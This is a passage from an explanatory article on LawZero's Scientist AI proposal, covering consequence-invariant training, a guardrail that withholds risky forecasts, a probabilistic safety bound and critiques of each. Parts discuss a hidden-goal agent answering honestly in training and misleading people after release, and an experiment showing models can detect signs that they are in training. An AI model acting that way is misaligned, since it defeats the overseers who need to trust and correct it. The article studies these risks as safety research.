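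Fornasiere and colleagues would ask only questions of this form during training, with many different printed numbers. Since each question specifies what the newspaper prints, the Predictor can't make its answer more accurate by changing what depositors read. Fornasiere and colleagues say evaluating these answers accurately is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and including the results in the dataset.

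They also suggest splitting the training objective in two. One part would learn explanations from past records, and the other would use those explanations to answer questions about the future. Errors in the second part could not change the explanations, so the Predictor would have no incentive to adopt a false belief about the past for the sake of its implications about the future. They have not yet shown that this split satisfies the formal definition.

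A separate program, the Scaffold, uses the Predictor's answers to decide what to release. For the bank, it searches for numbers that the Predictor would still give after taking into account the effects of printing them, and finds 10%, 60% and 90%. It then selects one using a written rule that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues would allow a rule that favours the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, presumably 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". That would presumably be 60%, the most uncertain of the three. Printing 60% makes a run six times as likely as printing 10% does, even though this effect plays no part in the choice.

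The Scaffold can also withhold an answer. Designers name a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer instead of nothing would raise the event's log-odds (the natural logarithm of its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening). If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system gives no prediction. Suppose the harmful event is a run on the bank, which has a 50% chance of happening if the newspaper prints no forecast.

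| What the newspaper prints | Chance of a run | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.4 |
| 90% | 90% | +2.2 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the Scaffold would release the 10% forecast and withhold the other two. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm, so the Scaffold withholds the figure.

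The system as a whole is therefore deliberately consequence-aware. The aim is to weigh outcomes in code that people can read rather than in the network, whose goals they can't easily inspect. Someone must still specify which outcomes are harmful. Bengio and colleagues reply that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it guides only the decision to release an answer. Training never optimises the Predictor to achieve or prevent the named event.

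The comparison with silence works only if silence is the cautious choice. In Hudson's intensive care unit, staff who see no forecast may give no extra care, and they give none after a forecast of 70% either. The guardrail would let the 70% forecast through because it adds no risk compared with silence, although a forecast of 90% would have prevented most of the deaths. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

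In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that LawZero also wants to build agents from the Predictor. Such an agent would choose actions based on how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The published safety argument covers only the Predictor.

### The safety bound

A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would have no hidden goal distorting its answers. Any real predictor will make errors, so Bengio and colleagues try to show that these errors are unlikely to combine in a way that causes serious harm.

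They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, releasing its answers raises the log-odds of a named harm by more than an acceptable amount. They then group all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts at random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. At every stage of training,

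probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the argument depends mainly on whether R and C are actually small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users, 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

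Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. It assumes that mistakes are independent, which their theorem does not, and a neural network's errors can have a common cause. If 1% of predictors relied on the false assumption that gradual persuasion is harmless, and that assumption caused all 10,000 mistakes, 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect such an assumption to conflict with the Predictor's other answers and so increase its training error, but they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant mistakes barely affect that error.

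Consequence invariance is the main reason to expect a small C. Training never rewards a predictor for causing the harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This could happen if networks that are good at general problem-solving also tend to develop goals, because training for accuracy would then select for both. The theorem allows for this, but the bound is useful only if the effect is much smaller than the initial rarity of dangerous predictors.

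Researchers can't calculate either number directly in practice. They could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument also assumes that training starts from a randomly initialized network. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by chance. An existing language model has already learned to imitate people, so the July paper rules out building the Predictor from one, although it suggests that experiments with such models could still provide useful evidence. According to Wiblin, training a system from scratch at the scale of today's leading models would cost billions of dollars, but LawZero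 had raised about $35 million.

Readers who doubt the claim about C can rely on a weaker result. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the system then becomes safe if the guardrail would be safe using the posterior itself. The guardrail may not meet this condition, because many small risks can add up. Suppose each release raises the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.1 and the effects accumulate. After 100 releases, a chance of one in a million could grow to about 2%. A developer would need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk from each answer.

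LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. The theorem also measures harm by what can be predicted from the posterior, so a hazard that barely appears in the data could get past the guardrail and fall outside the proof.

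### Whether invariant training makes a predictor blind

Historical records alone can't distinguish a blind predictor from an aware one, but LawZero would also train the Predictor on questions about the effects of a printed forecast. If it overestimated those effects, for example by predicting that printing 60% would lead to an 80% chance of a run, the objective would penalise it.

But the Predictor's answers to these questions also have effects, because the Scaffold uses them to choose what to print. Suppose the Predictor wrongly predicts a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper prints 10%. The Scaffold would then rule out 10% as a fixed point, leaving only 60% and 90%. As with the rejected treatment in Hudson's hospital, nobody would discover the error, because the newspaper would never print 10%.

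LawZero's training, by contrast, would never reward the Predictor for the result of its answer. In theory, it would even penalise the false answer, because the objective measures the distance from the posterior on these questions too. In practice, developers can only approximate the posterior, so the penalty is only as reliable as their approximation. If the approximation misses the error, training won't correct the false answer, though it still won't push the Predictor toward it.

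Writing about predictors in general, Hudson doubts that training a model on outcomes its predictions can't affect can teach it incentives that carry over to cases where they can. Hudson also argues that any process that selects for systems with a desirable property will select for agents that imitate that property. An agent with a hidden goal could answer every training question honestly and start misleading people only after release.

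Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would have to make consistent errors on the questions that matter for safety, and they expect few networks to do this by chance. They add that the system can base an answer on explanatory statements in ordinary language, each with a probability from the Predictor, so a hidden plan might become visible in its reasoning. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which its stated reasoning would not reveal.

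A hidden agent would also benefit from knowing when it was in training. An experiment listed by LawZero tested whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. One change simulated dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, usually only during training. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected the changes and located the sentence where they occurred, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss the possibility that a model could use this ability to recognize that it is in training, whatever the data contain. The experiment did not test whether models would behave differently as a result.

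### What testers can check from outside

Bengio and colleagues say that invariant training is hard to certify from a system's behaviour. In the random walk, a tester could ask for the forecasts at 3 and −3 and check that they add up to 100%. For a real bank, the tester would first have to find a reshuffle that changes the relevant events while preserving everything the prior implies about the rest of the world.

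Even in the random walk, the result would be hard to interpret. A predictor that gives 52% at 3 and 49% at −3 fails, though the discrepancy may be an ordinary error, while one that pulls the number toward zero passes. The earlier tests with a stated response function would reveal more about exaggeration, but little about whether training had been invariant. To check that, an auditor would need to inspect the training code, the data and the records of how the developer chose between saved versions.

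In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiments on consequence invariance, but it also omitted the July paper, so it may have been out of date. That same month, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially as guardrails for other AI systems.

### Learning causes from a fixed dataset

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without either causal assumptions or the ability to act. From records alone, a system might learn that banks often fail after newspapers predict a run, but not how many failed because of the prediction and how many were already in trouble. A predictor that confused the two would misjudge the effects of its own answers, and the Scaffold would then choose the wrong forecast.

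One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. A fixed dataset can also contain other people's experiments, such as the randomised trial of heart-trace warnings.

However, such evidence may not apply to a new predictor that people trust more. People's reactions to a predictor can depend on their experience with it, as with the sepsis warning system, and a dataset that ends before the Predictor's release can't contain any such experience. LawZero could include that experience in the next training run, but the next Predictor might affect people differently.

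### When several predictors interact

The safety argument covers a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several Predictors to future work. Suppose two newspapers each use a Scientist AI to forecast the bank run, and each forecast is based on the assumption that depositors will read only that newspaper. One Scaffold selects 10% because it leads to the least harm, and the other selects 60% because it commits to the least about the future. If depositors react to the average, 35%, the chance of a run is about 30%. Neither forecast is accurate, although each Predictor gave the correct answer to its Scaffold's query.

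Each system could include the other's forecast in its calculations, but the two would then have to adjust to each other, as the two companies' oracles did. Treating an answer as set from outside helps with copies, because a number that someone else has set is no longer evidence about what a copy will say. But one system's published forecast can still change the other's through ordinary cause and effect.

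This could matter as soon as the system is in use. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a design in which one or more supervisory models check an AI agent's proposed actions. For instance, before the agent installs a software patch, the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix a weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. If thousands of agents consult copies of the same Predictor, each answer affects what some agents do, and those actions can change the correct answers for the others.
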